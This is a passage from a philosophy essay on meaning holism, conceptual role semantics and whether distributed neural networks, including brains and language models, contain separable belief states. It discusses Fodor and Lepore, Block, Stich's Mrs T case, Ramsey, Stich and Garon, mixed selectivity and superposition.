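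This argument moves without justification from "there is no principled line" to "everything counts", as Fodor and Lepore object in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991). Block makes the same objection with the example of baldness. No principled line separates bald men from the rest, and a bald man can have some hairs, but nobody concludes that everyone is bald. Block nevertheless thinks the argument has some merit. If only analytic inferences can contribute to meaning, and there are no analytic inferences, then the molecularist has no inferences to choose from, and the holist has the same problem.

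This conclusion is hard to accept. Suppose Anna believes that dogs make good pets and later decides that they don't. The change would alter what she means by "dog" and "pet", so she wouldn't be rejecting the claim she used to accept. For the same reason, Ben couldn't disagree with her about dogs. Nor could she validly infer anything new, because adding a conclusion to her beliefs would change the meanings of the words in the premises. A child would have to master a whole language before learning any part of it. And people could understand each other only if they already shared all their beliefs, so they could never tell each other anything new.

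Holism also threatens psychology. Fodor and Lepore give the example of a psychological law that believing one is in immediate danger causes the release of adrenaline. If no two people ever share that belief, the law covers at most one person. Block answers that a law can generalise about contents without naming any. For example, anyone who wants a goal and believes that a certain action is necessary for it will try to perform that action, whatever the goal and the action. He admits that this law is trivial. He also compares the adrenaline example to the fact that slippery rocks on mountain tops can damage cars below, which is true but isn't a law of physics.

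Block agrees with Fodor and Lepore that a holistic state of any particular type will occur only rarely and briefly. He compares it to the configuration of a whole computer, including every cell on its hard disk. This is a serious concession, because the point of dividing a total state into partial states was that a partial state can recur alongside different ones. If holism is true, a belief is hardly more likely to recur than the total state of the mind.

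### From interaction to instability

Three claims often run together in this debate:

- What a state leads to depends on its companion states.
- We can define a state only together with other states.
- The content of a state changes with every change in the person's beliefs.

We can call them interaction, joint definition and instability. The umbrella table establishes interaction but not joint definition, because a thing's effects may depend on its surroundings even if its nature doesn't. A match lights only when oxygen is present, but a chemist can say what a match is without mentioning oxygen. To infer joint definition from interaction, we need the further premise that mental states, unlike matches, belong to their types because of their effects. An atomist can reject that premise and still accept that beliefs cause actions only in combination with desires.

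Defining states together doesn't show that they are unstable either. The Ramsey-Lewis method defines the belief in rain and the desire to stay dry together, but Anna's belief remains the same belief when she stops wanting to stay dry. It is defined by what it would lead to in combination with that desire, whether or not she has the desire.

The holist's argument therefore turns on what a "relation to other beliefs" is. If it is an inference that Anna actually makes, then she and Ben differ. But she concludes that her bus will be late only because she also believes that rain delays the buses. Give Ben that companion belief, and a bus to catch, and he will draw the same conclusion. Their beliefs about rain can have the same profile, and the difference between them lies in their other beliefs. (In a machine table, a single difference can change every state, as Block and Fodor showed, but those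 are total states.)

Even if content did depend on all of a person's actual beliefs, instability would follow only with another premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the argument assumes a one-to-one relation between contents and whatever determines them, so that any change in what determines them changes the contents. Many relations aren't like that. An election result depends on every vote, for example, but one voter can usually change sides without changing the winner. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that the familiar complaints about translation, disagreement and change of mind are really complaints about instability, and that a moderate holist can reject instability. Jackman also argues that someone can be a holist about what gives words their meanings and an atomist about the meanings themselves. Everything that English speakers say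 might help to settle that "dog" stands for dogs, while its meaning is just the set of dogs.

The comparison with elections shows that holism without instability is possible, but an election has a rule for counting votes. Without a similar rule for beliefs, we can't tell which changes of belief leave a content the same and which one finally changes it.

### Mrs T and McKinley

Profiles avoid instability easily, perhaps too easily. Stephen Stich, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983), describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Some weeks before her death, she could still answer, when asked what had happened to McKinley, that he had been assassinated. But she didn't know what an assassination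 was, what dying was, or whether McKinley or she herself had died.

Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and almost all of them said no. But suppose her illness affected only her memory. Stich imagines each belief as a sentence on a tiny screen inside the head, and the illness as erasing the sentences one by one until little remains except "McKinley was assassinated". If someone restored the other sentences, this one would combine with them as it used to. Its potential effects haven't changed, so by the standard of profiles it is the same belief.

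Stich points out that, on the kind of causal account he is criticising, a state's type depends on how it *would* interact with other states, not on which other states the person happens to have. He thinks that ordinary judgments about belief depend on both. In another example, his eight-year-old son says that E = mc². Stich is inclined to think that the boy doesn't believe what a physicist believes, even if the boy's state would do everything the physicist's does once the boy had learned enough physics.

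There is a reason to side with common sense and deny that Mrs T still has the belief, though a defender of profiles could insist that she has it and has merely lost the ability to do anything with it. If her lost memories were restored with "assassinated" and "elected" swapped throughout, the screen would read "Anyone who is elected is dead" and "Anyone who is assassinated takes office", and the surviving sentence would lead her to conclude that McKinley took office. Stich's version restores the screen as it was in her prime, but the surviving sentence doesn't determine that this is the right way to restore it, because it would combine just as readily with either set of memories.

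This is the problem of mirror-image roles again. Taken alone, the sentence about assassination and a sentence about election have the same pattern of potential effects, with the columns exchanged. The word she utters still differs, which is perhaps why one hesitates over the case. A person must have some other states to determine which pattern belongs to which sentence. Content therefore depends on some of the states a person actually has, but not all of them, and two people could share a belief while disagreeing about a great deal.

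In another of Stich's examples, future scientists believe that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was filled with hydrogen, but many of their other beliefs about hydrogen are radically different from ours. When asked whether these scientists share our belief about the airship, most people, he finds, want to say both yes and no.

### Which inferences count

A molecularist would say that knowing that the victim dies is part of believing that someone was assassinated, but knowing McKinley's dates is not. The objection is that this assumes a distinction Quine rejected. Philosophers have become more hopeful about drawing it in recent decades, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, but every proposal remains controversial.

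Separating analytic statements from the rest might not be enough to fix what a word means. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, lists the statements about cats that people usually count as analytic, such as that cats are animals and that cats are grown-up kittens. Dogs are also animals, and they are grown-up puppies. If we know the words only by their relations to each other, we can't tell from the two lists which is about cats. Adding that dogs bark would help, but that statement isn't analytic.

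Other philosophers choose the inferences differently. Akeel Bilgrami counts only those that matter in a given conversation. Someone who offers Ben sugar for his coffee needs to share his belief that sugar is sweet, but it doesn't matter what either of them thinks about sugarcane. This works less well for disagreements, because the belief in dispute is relevant to the conversation and the speakers don't share it. Implication-space semantics extends the work of Robert Brandom, who counts the inferences people *should* make, which vary less from person to person than those they do make. But if the price of gold rises far enough, people should no longer infer that a lump of gold is worth less than the same weight of platinum, even though the word "gold" surely hasn't changed its meaning.

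### Similar beliefs

Perhaps people don't need to have exactly the same beliefs, as long as their beliefs are similar. Suppose Anna and Ben each draw 20 inferences from the belief that it will rain, and 18 of them are the same. Between them they draw 22 distinct inferences, so the overlap is 18/22, or about 82 per cent.

But to count those 18 matches, we must already know that Anna's conclusion that the pavement will be wet is the same as Ben's. If any difference in belief changes every content, none of their conclusions is exactly the same, and the overlap is 0 out of 40. We could count two conclusions as matching when they are similar enough, but then we'd first have to measure how similar they are. One might try to calculate all the similarities at once, like the unknowns in simultaneous equations, but that requires some fixed points.

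Fodor and Lepore say that nobody has the slightest idea how to explain similarity of meaning, though they don't claim to have proved the idea hopeless. Block, who favours the similarity reply, concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions along which meanings are similar. In some cases, two people's beliefs hardly overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts someone who grew up in Omaha with someone who knows little more than its name.

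Since then, computer scientists have built models that do measure similarity. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, explain the simplest kind, which represents each word by how often it occurs near other words. They give a toy example:

| | near "paws" | near "bark" | near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| **cat** | 48 | 4 | 2 |
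| **bird** | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a list of coordinates, so each word is a point in a space. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two words, measured from the origin, which is 1 when they lie in the same direction. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". But if we leave out the column for "bark", the cosine for "dog" and "cat" rises above 0.99. Any measure of similarity depends on the dimensions of the space, and someone has to choose them. Fodor and Lepore had raised this problem against Paul Churchland's earlier theory of the same type.

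Grindrod and colleagues answer that what matters is which words are a word's nearest neighbours, not its position in a particular space. One can compare lists of neighbours even between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. To test how stable these lists are, they built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which repeats a small vocabulary over about 522,000 words. In this model, the nearest neighbours of "know" included "understand", "see" and "think". They then added a very short story by Ernest Hemingway, and also trained a larger model on Wikipedia and the Stanford Encyclopedia. They conclude that meanings do shift as the text grows, but that words with frequent and consistent uses change less.

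This is good evidence that a system in which everything depends on everything else need not be very unstable. It is weaker evidence that two minds can share a state, because the comparison relies on spelling. We can check whether "think" is close to "know" in both models because both contain words with those spellings. Anna's and Ben's internal states have no common spelling that we could use to decide which of them to compare.

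States in different minds might be matched by the overall structure of the networks they belong to. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models converge on a shared structure of relations among concepts, and that this structure predicts how well the models perform on other tasks. It suggests that such models could give conceptual role semantics a computational basis. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can arrange their representations similarly while responding to different properties of the input. For instance, a system that orders cities by latitude and one that orders them by coldness could produce nearly the same order. Matching structure is some evidence of matching content, but it doesn't settle what the content is.

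### Fitting most of the role

In reply, Lewis suggested in 1995 that a state need only fit most of a role, which keeps the idea that people share exactly the same belief. Block explains this with three inferences, A, B and C, that are closely connected with the meaning of "if". We can define "if" as whatever satisfies A and B, or A and C, or B and C. Someone who accepts only A and B and someone who accepts only A and C then mean the same thing by "if" and can disagree about B.

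This differs from the similarity reply because the same definition applies to everyone's states, so nobody has to compare Anna's states directly with Ben's. Lewis usually draws such definitions from common knowledge, and he doesn't need to claim that any of it is analytic. It is less clear what common knowledge could define the belief about McKinley, let alone a belief about a new theory of hydrogen.

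Block mentions another problem: a looser definition may fit more than one thing. If any two of the three sentences about Anna's umbrella are enough, her desire to stay dry fits the definition of the belief in rain, because only the sentence about black clouds distinguishes the two. Lewis can answer that the right assignment fits best because it satisfies all three sentences. But if Ben is blind, the sentence about clouds is false of him under either assignment, so both fit equally well.

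### Content from the world

Fodor's solution is to deny that conceptual roles determine meaning. On his view, "dog" means dog because of some relation between the word and dogs, perhaps that dogs cause people to use it. He and Lepore call this kind of view Old Testament semantics, and they call theories based on conceptual roles New Testament semantics. If Fodor is right, two people can share the concept of a dog whatever else they believe. He accepted that there could even be a mind with only one belief. Mrs T came close to having such a mind, but most people deny that she believed that McKinley was assassinated.

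Frege's classic objection is that two names for one thing can differ in meaning. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both name Venus, but someone may believe that the Morning Star rises in the morning without believing that the Evening Star does. Mistakes raise another problem. On a dark night, a cow may cause Anna to think "horse". If a thought is about whatever causes it, her thought is about horses or cows in the dark, and she has made no mistake. We might rule out such causes by mentioning what else she believes about the conditions, but then content no longer depends on the world alone. It is also hard to see what would have to cause the thought expressed by a word like "unless".

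A theory that relies only on roles has a matching defect. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) considers "and", the word for which conceptual role semantics works best because the rules for using it are simple. From "A and B" one can infer A and can infer B, and from A and B together one can infer "A and B". A language model's output might follow these rules perfectly. The paper argues that "and" would express conjunction only if the sentences that replace A and B already had content, which the rules don't provide.

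Block combines the two approaches in a two-part theory of meaning. The internal part is a word's conceptual role, and the other part is what the word refers to. Putnam's Twin Earth is just like Earth except that another substance, XYZ, takes the place of H₂O, and people there call it "water". Someone on Earth and their internally identical twin share the internal part, called narrow content, but they refer to different things by "water". Narrow content explains what people do, and reference explains how they can communicate and disagree.

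The second part can also provide the fixed points that the similarity reply lacked. We can match Anna's conclusion about the pavement with Ben's because both refer to pavements, and then count how many inferences they share. But it is hard to explain what connects the two parts. Fodor and Lepore ask why a word couldn't have the same narrow content as "water" and refer to the number four. If the answer is that a role connected with drinking and rain is unsuitable for a number, then the role partly determines the reference, and the two parts are no longer independent.

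Block argues that narrow content is holistic. He imagines two children who grow up internally alike, one in a community where "grug" means beer and the other in a community where it means whisky. At ten, neither knows anything that would reveal the difference, so their narrow contents are the same. By twelve, one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it is whisky, and Block says that their narrow contents now differ. Since this information is ordinary, he concludes that ordinary learning changes narrow content all the time. But one could instead count the new information as a companion belief. If exchanging "grug is beer" for "grug is whisky" would make the first child think about grug just as the second does, their profiles for "grug" haven't diverged.

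### Brown cows

Fodor and Lepore have an argument against conceptual role semantics that is based on compositionality and doesn't depend on whether people share beliefs. A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its grammatical structure and the meanings of its parts. Compositionality explains how people can understand sentences they have never heard.

Suppose Anna thinks that brown cows are dangerous, but doesn't think that other cows or other brown things are. She infers "dangerous" from "brown cow", so this inference is part of the inferential role of "brown cow", but it doesn't seem to come from the roles of "brown" and "cow". Since meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not, meanings can't be inferential roles.

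Replacing inferences with degrees of belief doesn't seem to help. Anna, for example, might know of 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, with ten brown cows belonging to both groups. Nine of those ten are dangerous, and nothing else in either group is. For her, the probability of being dangerous is 0.9 per cent for a cow and 0.9 per cent for a brown thing, but 90 per cent for a brown cow.

A defender of inferential role semantics could count only analytic inferences as part of meaning. "Brown cow" implies "brown" because of how the phrase is built, so those inferences are compositional. But this requires the analytic–synthetic distinction, so Fodor and Lepore conclude that one can't accept both compositionality and inferential role semantics while rejecting the distinction. This also undermines the argument for holism. If there is a principled distinction, the holist is wrong to say that no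 line separates the inferences that determine meaning from those that don't, and if there isn't, meanings aren't inferential roles.

Block replies that we can include "dangerous if brown" in the role of "cow". (His own example is "dangerous if rattling", for snakes.) The role of the phrase then follows from the roles of its parts. Only someone who already rejects holism could exclude such inferences from the role of "cow", so the argument adds nothing to the older complaint about holism. He makes a similar point about probabilities. On that theory, the meaning of "This cow is dangerous" is a whole function rather than the single figure of 0.9 per cent, and the function includes the 90 per cent that applies if the cow is brown.

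Block's proposal guarantees compositionality, but it does so by lookup, the method that produced Aunt Bubbles's replies. The value of a sentence is a pair: the set of all inferences to it and the set of all inferences from it. The value of a word is the set of such pairs for every sentence that contains it. To find the value of "Water floats ships", we search the value of "water" for the right pair. Block agrees that this doesn't explain how a person constructs the meaning of a new sentence, and leaves that to a separate theory of how people represent the meanings of words.

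Profiles suggest another reply. Anna infers "dangerous" from "brown cow" only when she also believes that brown cows are dangerous, so the inference belongs to the column for that companion belief. If she lost the belief, the phrase would still seem to mean what it did. Fodor and Lepore would no doubt ask whether the inference from "cow" to "animal" also depends on a companion belief, that cows are animals, or is part of thinking of something as a cow. On the profile view, that depends on whether Anna could lose the belief and otherwise go on thinking about cows as before. Quine's doubts don't rule out an answer, but it may differ from person to person, and if every such belief turns out to be removable, the problem of Mrs T returns.

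If the meaning of "cow" had parts, and "animal" were one of them, the inference from "cow" to "animal" would be just like the one from "brown cow" to "brown". Fodor and Lepore say that assuming meanings have such parts begs the question against Quine. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether language models now provide evidence that they do. A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that rebuilds a language model's patterns of activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. People can interpret many of these features, so perhaps the meaning of "king" consists of features such as *royal* and *masculine* rather than its relations to "queen" and "prince".

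Grindrod doubts that the features found by auto-encoders are parts of word meanings. One could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips, and rebuild many words from a stock of shared strips, without learning anything about what the words mean. Unlike the strips, features tend to be interpretable, but they don't look much like parts of meanings. When he examined the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature was for forms of the word "grow", which leaves little for other features to add. Features in another model included references to air conditioning systems and to the keyword "namespace" in computer code. Some auto-encoders also have up to 34 million features, far more than there are words. He concludes that the holistic picture of these models survives, provided the features are countable.

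Brandom responds to Fodor and Lepore by denying that a theory of meaning has to be compositional. He says a holistic semantics can be "fully recursive" instead. We can calculate the meaning of a complex sentence from the meanings of all the sentences one level simpler, even if it doesn't follow from the meanings of its own parts. Similarly, we can calculate a football team's league position from every team's points, but not from its own points alone. Brandom thinks this recursiveness is enough to explain how people learn a language and understand new sentences.

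The reply shows that holism doesn't make meanings impossible to calculate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Fodor and Lepore would have to prove that a language *must* be compositional, not just that a compositional one would be easier to learn. But a speaker who had to consult the whole language to understand one new sentence would have much more to do than one who needed only the sentence's parts. Semanticists who treat the meaning of "dog" as something like the set of dogs have also, so far, explained far more about how sentences work than those who treat it as a set of inferences.

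## Whether a distributed network has separable states

A state has a profile only if it can occur in combination with different sets of other states, as each lamp in the ring can. The states of brains and artificial neural networks may not be separate in the way the lamps are. Many artificial networks, and probably brains, use distributed storage, in which many units help store each item and each unit helps store many items.

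An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies the activity arriving over each connection by that connection's weight and adds up the results. Training changes the weights until the network gives the right answers. Suppose a network with two input units and one output unit must answer 1 ("true") to a statement with the code (1, 1) and 0 ("false") to a statement with the code (1, −1). Weights of ½ and ½ do this, since ½ + ½ = 1 and ½ − ½ = 0. If the network must later answer 1 to both statements, the weights have to become 1 and 0. Both weights change although only one answer does, so neither weight stores the answer to a single statement.

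### The argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon

Everyday psychology seems to treat beliefs and desires as separable states. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. We assume that she may have gone there today only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though her desire to send e-mail would have been enough on its own. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which.

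These examples come from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as states with content that people can gain or lose one at a time, and that can cause something on one occasion and do nothing on another.
2. Some networks store all their items in the same weights, so that every answer depends on many weights, and each of those weights also helps to store other items.
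3. In such a network, it makes no sense to ask whether its representation of one particular item helped to produce an answer.
4. The network therefore contains nothing that we could identify with a belief.
5. So if a network of this kind is the best psychological account of human memory, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues took no view on whether such networks are the best account. They also excluded networks that only show how a brain might carry out processes psychologists describe in other terms. The last step requires a further judgement, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Astronomers rejected Ptolemy's theory but still believed in the planets, whereas physicists decided that caloric, the fluid they had once identified with heat, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues thought that beliefs, like caloric, would turn out not to exist, though they admitted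 that no general rule decides such cases.

To illustrate the second premise, they trained a network on sixteen statements about animals, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have fleas"). The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights if each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then also gave the right answers to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", two statements it had not been trained on.

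Ramsey and colleagues trained another network in the same way on the sixteen statements and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, which gives every statement its own node, adding a statement only requires adding a node. But the two trained networks differed in many places, and the researchers could not point to anything in the second one that stored the fact about eggs.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because two networks trained on the same statements usually differ throughout if they start from different random weights. The differences may therefore have little to do with eggs. A more informative test would have been to look for a change to the first network that altered only its answer about eggs.

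Ramsey and colleagues added that the networks that could store "Dogs have fur" have nothing useful in common at the level of units and weights. This needn't worry a functionalist, who expects different realisers to play the same role.

### Where the separate states might be

Perhaps the separate states are patterns of activity. When the first network received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units had activities of 21, 75, 73 and 12 per cent, and each of the other statements produced a different pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last longer than these patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, but a network has such a pattern only while it is processing the statement, and has only one at a time. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they could make no sense of the claim that one such disposition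 was active and another idle while the network answered a given question.

The whole pattern is a total state, though, and several partial states can be present at once, as in the ring of lamps. This network's real limitation is that it receives a single statement, answers, and starts again. It never draws a conclusion from two beliefs, so nothing in it corresponds to Clouseau's inference and, unsurprisingly, we can't say which belief was used. A network that kept several things active at once might let us answer that question clearly.

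We might also find separate states by describing the weights differently. In the two-weight network, the answer to (1, 1) is the sum of the weights, and the answer to (1, −1) is their difference, the first weight minus the second. When the weights went from ½ and ½ to 1 and 0, the sum stayed at 1 and the difference rose from 0 to 1. So the sum and the difference can change separately, and the difference is idle whenever the network answers (1, 1). This works because the two codes are perpendicular. If we add a statement with the code (1, 0), its answer is half the sum plus half the difference, so changing either one changes the answer.

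Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden scheme in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that one was likely. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel responded by describing a very simple distributed network in which, according to Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), one can add or delete a single representation. One may still ask whether the parts of their network that act separately are also the distributed ones.

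Andy Clark tried to do without separate parts. Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?* that Clark counts a belief as a cause of an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich replies that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

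Either of Clouseau's beliefs is enough to support his conclusion, so removing only one doesn't show which he used. But some process led him from his beliefs to the conclusion, and perhaps he recalled the train and never thought of the hotel. If a network has intermediate states of this kind, an investigator could examine them to find out which belief was used.

### Whether beliefs have to be separate in the network

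Egan denies that the third premise follows from the second, because a representation can be spread over many units and still be a cause. She also thinks that beliefs could be separate by the standards of everyday psychology but not by those of a theory of networks. She compares such beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in the body's development even though the complicated chemical structure that realises it probably has no special significance in biochemistry.

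Egan points out that children can attribute beliefs and desires competently by the age of six or seven. Nothing suggests that they have any opinion about how the mind stores beliefs. She concludes that everyday psychology requires internal states that have content and cause behaviour, but requires almost nothing about how those states are realised. This would still rule out a robot whose limbs Martian scientists moved by remote control. The robot would not be acting on its own beliefs, however human it looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* lists Daniel Dennett and John Heil among others who think that Ramsey and colleagues read too much into everyday psychology.

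Egan is probably right about the children. But if Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel, something in him must be different than if he had relied on the other, even if no one has a view about what it is. The gene passes this kind of test, since two people can differ in whether they have the sickle-cell version and otherwise have the same genes. A distributed belief needs to pass a similar test under some description of the network, though it doesn't need its own units.

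Requiring that a belief be able to change entirely alone may be too strict. Egan observes that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. Stich came to doubt that his own question had an answer. If everyday psychology is wrong about a great deal, whether "belief" still refers to something depends on how the terms of seriously mistaken theories refer, and he no longer thought there was a correct account of that.

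### Neurons that respond to combinations

Four of the sixteen statements show why the network of Ramsey and colleagues couldn't have managed without hidden units:

| | have legs | have fins |
|---|---|---|
| **Dogs** | true | false |
| **Fish** | false | true |

The input code uses eight units for the animal and eight for the property. Without hidden units, the animal and the property would each add a fixed amount to the output unit's total. The two true statements would then have the same combined total as the two false ones, because each pair includes both animals and both properties. So the totals couldn't be high for both true statements and low for both false ones. This is the exclusive-or problem, since a statement is false if exactly one of the conditions "dog" and "legs" holds. To solve it, the hidden units must respond to combinations of animal and property.

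Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also respond to combinations. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues studied them in monkeys in 2013, and *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) credits them with the term "mixed selectivity". A neuron has pure selectivity if it responds to only one feature. If it responds to several, the mixture is linear when their effects are additive and non-linear when they interact. The table shows four imaginary neurons:

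| | Pure: dog | Pure: legs | Linear mixture | Non-linear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dogs, legs** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Dogs, fins** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Fish, legs** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Fish, fins** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple readout is a cell that forms a weighted sum of these activities and compares it with a threshold. The linear mixture adds nothing new, because it is just the sum of the two pure neurons' activities. With the non-linear mixture, the readout can start from 1, subtract both pure activities and add twice the non-linear activity. This gives the correct answers, 1, 0, 0 and 1.

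There are sixteen ways to divide four combinations into "true" and "false". A simple readout of the two pure neurons can produce fourteen of them, all except the exclusive-or and its opposite. Adding the non-linear neuron makes all sixteen possible. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, which can be divided in 256 ways. Pure neurons allow only 104 of these, but enough non-linear neurons allow all 256.

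The number of classifications available to a simple readout grows exponentially with the code's dimensionality, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify its patterns of activity. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, Rigotti and colleagues analysed prefrontal activity while monkeys performed a memory task. They found that dimensionality was higher when neurons responded to non-linear mixtures of conditions than when they responded to single conditions or linear mixtures.

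Such neurons can arise without much design. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) reports simulations of a reservoir, a network whose internal connections stay fixed while only its readout learns. In 30 simulations with 1,000 units each, the activity of 99.9 per cent of the units, on average, showed a statistical interaction between the choice and the phase of the task. But random wiring may not fully explain real neurons. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) analysed recordings from monkeys that saw two images in turn and then waited a second before responding. Models with fixed random inputs only partly explained the mixed selectivity in these recordings.

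If nearly every unit in an untrained reservoir is mixed, finding mixed neurons doesn't show that the brain uses the combinations they respond to. Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) reports that 21.6 per cent of the units in a trained network responded to both the task rule and the stimulus, but a unit could combine the two purely linearly and still meet that description. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (2021) raises the possibility that a neuron that looks mixed is responding to some variable that nobody has identified yet.

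### When a code keeps variables separate

High dimensionality makes it harder to generalize. If every combination of animal and property had its own neuron, a readout could divide the combinations in any way, but what it learned about dogs with legs would not transfer to dogs with fins. The code would have the same weakness as the courier's list of routes. With pure neurons, a readout trained to tell dogs from fish using statements about legs would also work for statements about fins, but it couldn't solve the exclusive-or.

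A code can have some of both advantages. Suppose we drop the linear neuron from the table and weaken the non-linear one so that its response to dogs with legs is 0.2 instead of 1. Changing "fish" to "dogs" now changes the activity of the remaining three neurons by (1, 0, 0.2) if the property is legs and by (1, 0, 0) if it is fins. These changes point in almost the same direction (their cosine is 0.98, compared with 0.71 before), so what a readout learns about dogs in one case nearly carries over to the other. The readout can still solve the exclusive-or by multiplying the weak neuron's activity by ten instead of two, but this also multiplies any noise in that neuron by ten.

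The brain may also use different codes at different times. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports an experiment in which primates decided whether two successive numbers were the same or different. Activity in the prefrontal cortex at first combined the numbers with details such as their order. Later it represented the decision in a low-dimensional form that didn't depend on the particular numbers, and a readout of the decision also worked for new pairs. Judging "same or different" is an exclusive-or problem, so it makes sense for the numbers to mix before the result separates from them. Some neurons responded only to number or only to the decision, alongside others with mixed responses. A population can therefore represent variables separately even if not every neuron in it responds to a single variable.

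According to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025), one advantage of non-linear mixing is that a population of neurons can code several variables, and one can be read out with little interference from the others. That is possible if each variable has its own direction in the space of population activity, even though individual neurons mix the variables. How other brain areas separate the signals is less clear.

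### More features than units

A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the activities of many units. An artificial network with two units has only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than two features if it accepts some interference. This is called superposition. (Philosophers also describe the weights of distributed networks as superposed, but here the word applies to activity.)

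A two-unit network can represent three features, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart. Each active feature moves the activity one step in its own direction, and the readout for a feature measures how far the activity extends in that feature's direction.

| Active features | Activity of the two units | Readout for A | Readout for B | Readout for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
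| **A and B** | (½, 0.87) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| **A, B and C** | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats negative readouts as 0, it can perfectly identify any feature that is active alone. Two features active together each appear at half strength, and all three together look the same as none. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once. Larger networks can represent many more features with little interference, because two random directions among 1,000 units are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude. Many researchers think language models use superposition to represent far more features than they have units, so they use sparse autoencoders to look for the features' directions.

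In the example, the first unit's activity is A minus half of B minus half of C. The three features can't be separated by studying that unit alone, but the mixture is linear and the features remain distinct as directions. Whether they are separable states in a stronger sense depends on which combinations we consider. Removing A when only A is active changes the readout for A from 1 to 0. Removing it when all three are active changes that readout from 0 to −1, but the network's output for A stays the same.

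### What counts as one state

A single neuron is the right unit when it responds to one thing and later processes depend on it for information about that thing. Some neurons in the number experiment may be like this, but the first unit in the superposition example is not. A complete pattern of activity is usually too large a unit because it is a total state, which will rarely recur.

Directions are better candidates for separable states, since several can be present at once and each can recur in different combinations. But not every state has to be a single direction. Egan reports Paul Smolensky's example of a network that represents coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar. The parts of the patterns that stand for coffee have only a family resemblance, and no part is exactly the same in all three.

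Martin Davies argued from such cases that distributed networks have no concepts, and so no beliefs. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and infers the same about Elmer, uses the same grasp of the concept *bachelor* both times. Davies thought that this required a single internal state that produces both inferences. Egan replies that everyday psychology includes no account of how people exercise such a capacity. Someone who individuates states by their profiles can accept that there is a single state but identify it with a region of activity, a set of patterns that lead to the same results when combined with the same other states. The patterns for coffee could be interchangeable in this way without being identical.

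Without some restriction on regions, an investigator could draw them afterwards to fit, as Putnam did with the rock. The network's later units must respond alike to the patterns in a region, including patterns the investigator did not use to draw it. Similarly, moving the activity along a direction must have the expected effect in new combinations, which researchers can test only by intervening.

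A direction that meets this requirement may still not be a belief. A direction for the Golden Gate Bridge might be active whether a language model is generating a description of the bridge, a question about it or a denial that it is in San Francisco. *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* describes Chalmers's 2025 proposal to interpret networks in terms of attitudes to whole propositions, such as the belief that the bridge is in San Francisco. That belief must connect the bridge with the city and differ from a desire or a mere supposition with the same content. It might consist of several directions related in a certain way, in which case no single direction would have its profile.

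## Testing for a representation by swapping internal states

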